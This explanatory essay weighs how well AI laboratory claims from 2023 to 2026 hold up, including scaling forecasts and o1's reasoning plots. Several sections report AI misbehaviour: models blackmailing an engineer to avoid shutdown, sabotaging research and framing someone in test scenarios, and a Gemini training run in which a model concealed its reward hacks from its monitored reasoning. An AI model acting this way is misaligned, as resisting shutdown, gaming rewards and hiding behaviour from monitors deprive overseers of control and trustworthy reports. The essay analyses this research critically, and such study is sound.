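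The cancellation also shows a selection problem in any plot of safety scores against release date. Laboratories hold back some models because of their safety scores, so the released models are not a representative sample of those trained. Suppose a laboratory trains seven models in a row, whose rates of misbehaviour are 10, 14, 8, 12, 7, 13 and 11 per cent. A straight line fitted to all seven is flat. If the laboratory releases a model only when its rate is lower than that of the last one released, the public sees 10, 8 and 7 per cent, which looks like steady improvement.

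Actual release decisions are less strict than this. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 despite its slightly worse audit score. Holding back a badly behaved model also protects users, so the improvement among released models can be real for them. But that improvement comes from the choice of which models to release and shouldn't be credited to compute or better training. To estimate the effects of compute and training, researchers would also need the shelved models' scores.

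## Which laboratory claims hold up

Laboratories choose which models to release and which results to publish, and outsiders can seldom repeat the work. Readers can still ask what a laboratory changed, what it kept the same and what else could explain the result. Five well-known claims made between 2023 and 2026 vary widely in how well they hold up.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It related loss *L* to training compute *C* with the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *b* is negative and *c* is the irreducible loss. It measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, using no results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the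 curve.

OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. This forecast used the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem:

−average(log pass rate) = α*C*^(−*k*)

Taking logarithms makes results from small models more informative, because pass rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent, which both look like zero on an ordinary plot, are as far apart on a logarithmic scale as 10 and 100 per cent. The method still needs problems that small models sometimes solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and plotted the third-easiest group, which had 23 problems. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

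The report also gave an example of a trend that reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, models must judge whether a bet was worth taking given what the person knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. Anyone extending the earlier curve would have predicted a further decline.

The loss forecast is strong evidence because it came from a scaling ladder and OpenAI could not have picked the formula after seeing the result. It supports a causal claim about compute if "more compute" means more compute spent according to OpenAI's own scaling recipe. OpenAI did not disclose that recipe, the model's size or its training compute, and the horizontal axis showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so other developers could not use the slope. OpenAI might also have been less willing to publish a forecast that had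 failed.

### The o1 plots

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the reasoning model o1 with two plots of its accuracy on AIME. One showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with test-time compute, the compute a model uses while answering. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, so readers could not calculate either slope. For example, a 40-point rise would be 20 points per tenfold increase in compute if the axis covered a hundredfold range, but 10 if it covered a ten-thousandfold range.

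OpenAI also didn't explain in the post how it produced the points. If the training plot shows checkpoints from a single run, anything else that changed during the run could explain the rise. The model's reasoning, for example, often gets longer during reinforcement learning, so the two plots may partly show the same gain. For the test-time plot, OpenAI didn't explain how it varied the compute. In Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 experiment, changing that method reversed the slope.

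The post's results for repeated sampling are easier to interpret because OpenAI used the same model on the same questions. It compared single answers with a majority vote over 64 answers, which takes about 64 times the test-time compute.

| Model | AIME, single answer | AIME, vote of 64 | GPQA, single answer | GPQA, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
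| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On AIME, voting added about 4 points for GPT-4o, 12 for o1-preview and 9 for o1. In log-odds the gains are much closer, at 0.41, 0.49 and 0.54, so most of the difference in points comes from where each model started. On GPQA, voting added 5 points or more for GPT-4o and o1-preview but less than one for o1. The claim that o1 improves with test-time compute therefore held on AIME but only barely on GPQA, at least for compute spent on voting.

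In the same post, OpenAI cited o1-preview's better resistance to jailbreaks as evidence that reasoning ability directly benefits robustness. On its set of challenging prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 71.4 per cent for GPT-4o to 93.4 per cent for o1-preview. But OpenAI had also taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and the two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning ability from that of the extra safety training. Later experiments by Zaremba and colleagues are much better evidence because they varied the amount of reasoning within one model.

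Published studies of reinforcement learning have since supplied the numbers missing from the training plot. The largest early one was *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It fitted S-shaped curves of the form

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

where *R*₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, while many others only helped the model approach it with less compute. Curves fitted to smaller amounts of training also predicted the results of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

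An S-shaped curve can look straight over a wide range of compute. Suppose *R*₀ is 20 per cent, *A* is 80 per cent, *B* is 1 and *C*mid is 10 units of compute. The score is then 25.5 per cent at 1 unit, 50 at 10 and 74.5 at 100, so each of the first two tenfold increases adds 24.5 points. The third adds only 5. A laboratory that plotted only the first three points would see a perfect log-linear trend. Meta's log-linear curve for Muse Spark could also be the straight-looking part of an S-shaped curve.

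OpenAI was right about the direction of both trends, and other laboratories have since found gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning. But the original plots give no basis for estimating how much either contributed to o1's score or how far the gains would continue.

### Training Claude not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude and other models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behavior out. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

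| Added training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Of the five claims, this one comes closest to the ideal experiment, because the starting model and the tests stayed the same and only the added data differed. The amount of data does not explain the ranking, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set. The 3 per cent figure may make the method look slightly better than it is, because it comes from the best of several instructions they tried for producing the ethical discussion.

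Most importantly, training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in these tests but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice to users did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, although its training data looked much less like the tests. A plot of blackmail against the number of practice dilemmas would have shown a steady decline caused by the training, but it would have been a poor guide to whether the model was safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

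Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the practice dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

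Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their ablations support this only in part. Misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent when they left out the last step in producing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each response to better fit Anthropic's written principles. But rewriting could change the advice as well as the reasoning behind it, and could improve the text in other ways. A cleaner test would keep the advice the same and change only the explanation.

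Their account of why Claude blackmailed in the first place is weaker still. They considered three possible causes: flawed behavioural training, side effects of other training, or safety training that didn't cover an AI using tools on its own. They favour the third, partly because better safety data reduced the problem. But a treatment can work without correcting the original cause, as aspirin does for a headache. They also note that misbehaviour did not increase during reinforcement learning, but they ran that test on a smaller class of model and used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it can't rule out the tasks that teach coding and other skills as a cause.

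Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in fiction would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this idea. If they are right, some of the 22 per cent comes from how the model continues stories, and the rate in real work could be quite different.

The same training can have different effects in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. So a laboratory that uses the same advice data on a different pretrained model should not expect the same fall from 22 to 1 per cent.

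Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in December, was less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Because this is a general judgement, it does not overturn the May comparisons, which themselves included a clear case of poor generalisation. But it is a reason not to assume that the advice data would work equally well on later models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

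### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

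The 61 per cent fall probably means that the model used fewer telltale words, including in cases where it still admitted the hack. People often describe it as a fall in the number of hacks the model openly discussed, but that does not fit the other figures. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, mentioning 89 of the hacks and leaving out 11. If hacking rose in line with the suspicious features, there would be 126 hacks at the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 left out. The number mentioned would have fallen by only about 10 per cent, while the number left out would have roughly quadrupled.

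An accident like this can be useful evidence because Google did not add the penalty in response to the model's behavior. But training time is still a confounder. Google partly controlled for it by examining a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

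The passage gives no such comparison for the unmentioned hacks. If their share stayed at 11 per cent in the comparison run, the penalty explains the whole rise of 25 points. But if hacking in that run also rose from 100 to 126 cases while mentions stayed at 89, the model would have left 37 of the 126 unmentioned, or about 29 per cent, without any penalty on its reasoning. The penalty would then explain only about 7 of the 25 points. Google could settle this by publishing the same two figures for the comparison run.

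Even with those figures, there would be only one run of each kind, and the result might not hold for other models. Cheng reports that Gemini models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with less control might respond to the penalty by hacking less, or keep mentioning its hacks and lose reward.

Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The evidence is good enough for that decision, because the penalty made hacking harder to see and there is no sign that it made hacking rarer. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that the penalty tripled the rate of silent hacking. Research on which training pressures make a trait more common is only starting. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure these pressures, which could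 eventually replace arguments based on accidents.

### What made Anthropic's progress speed up

Finally, Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its models had been improving faster than before, and argued that AI assistance was not the reason. The cause matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI research so automated that it compresses roughly two years of progress into one, since that kind of acceleration could lead to more acceleration.

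To measure the pace, Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score per model, using an adapted version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists this ratio for each starting point of the second line.

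| Second line begins at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three ratios depend heavily on Mythos Preview's score, which has wide error bars because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. In the bottom row, the later line depends on little else, since Opus 4.6 was the model just before Mythos Preview. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 soon afterwards, it placed that model about 1 point above the older trend line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. At the older pace of 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score cannot show whether the faster pace at the frontier continued.

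Nobody deliberately varied any factor in this comparison, so the slope cannot reveal a cause. Anthropic acknowledges this and offers four other arguments. First, it interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Second, any AI help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the bend is not evidence of what Mythos Preview itself can do. Third, higher productivity does not speed up progress by the same amount, partly because researchers also need compute to test ideas. Finally, when staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery on its own, its contribution usually turned out to be smaller than it first seemed.

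The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits that they are the hardest for outsiders to check, because the research is secret. The people interviewed may underestimate how much a tool helped them, or prefer to take the credit themselves. The interviews also cover only the gains that Anthropic could identify, so they could miss many small improvements in coding or data preparation that add up but that no one thought of as an advance. More compute is another possible explanation, and Anthropic does not address in this argument how much more Mythos Preview used than its predecessors.

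The productivity argument relies on a number that Anthropic did not publish. In a survey, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculates that this speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than two, and that reaching two would take roughly ten times as much uplift. A simple way to connect these figures is

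*m* = *u*^ε

where *u* is the gain in productivity, *m* is the gain in the pace of progress and ε is how strongly the pace responds. If *m* reaches 2 only when *u* is about 40, then ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. With ε at 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace and meet the threshold. The estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues used give labour a weight of about two-thirds in research effort. A fourfold gain in labour would then increase research effort about 2.5 times. That is not the same quantity as overall progress, but it suggests that reasonable people could choose a much higher ε than Anthropic did.

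Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the survey figure. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI tools if all its technical employees worked four times as fast. According to the post, it is unclear whether Anthropic meant this or how far the company endorses the figure. Staff may have been thinking mainly of tasks that AI does well. If AI makes half of someone's work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 55 per cent of the time, which makes that person only about 1.8 times as productive. A lower survey figure would support Anthropic's conclusion, but it would also mean that the survey was a poor measure.

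Anthropic also argues that if the slope has not risen, AI cannot be speeding up progress much. This assumes that everything else has stayed the same. If good ideas were becoming harder to find and the pace would otherwise have fallen by 30 per cent, AI could make research about 1.4 times as fast and the line would stay straight.

METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about the research advances. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a confidential supplement that METR had received earlier, for a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The supplement included some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. These reviewers can check whether the evidence matches Anthropic's description, but they cannot observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without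 AI.

Anthropic's conclusion that humans produced most of the speed-up before Mythos Preview is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish it. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for acceleration caused by AI, but it was less confident in this judgement than for any earlier model. In July 2026, it again judged that Claude Opus 5 fell short. By the autumn, Davidson believed that AI labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress. Both could be right, because they describe different months. A better estimate would come from randomly assigning some research projects to work without AI, or with an older model, and comparing how far each group got with the same compute.
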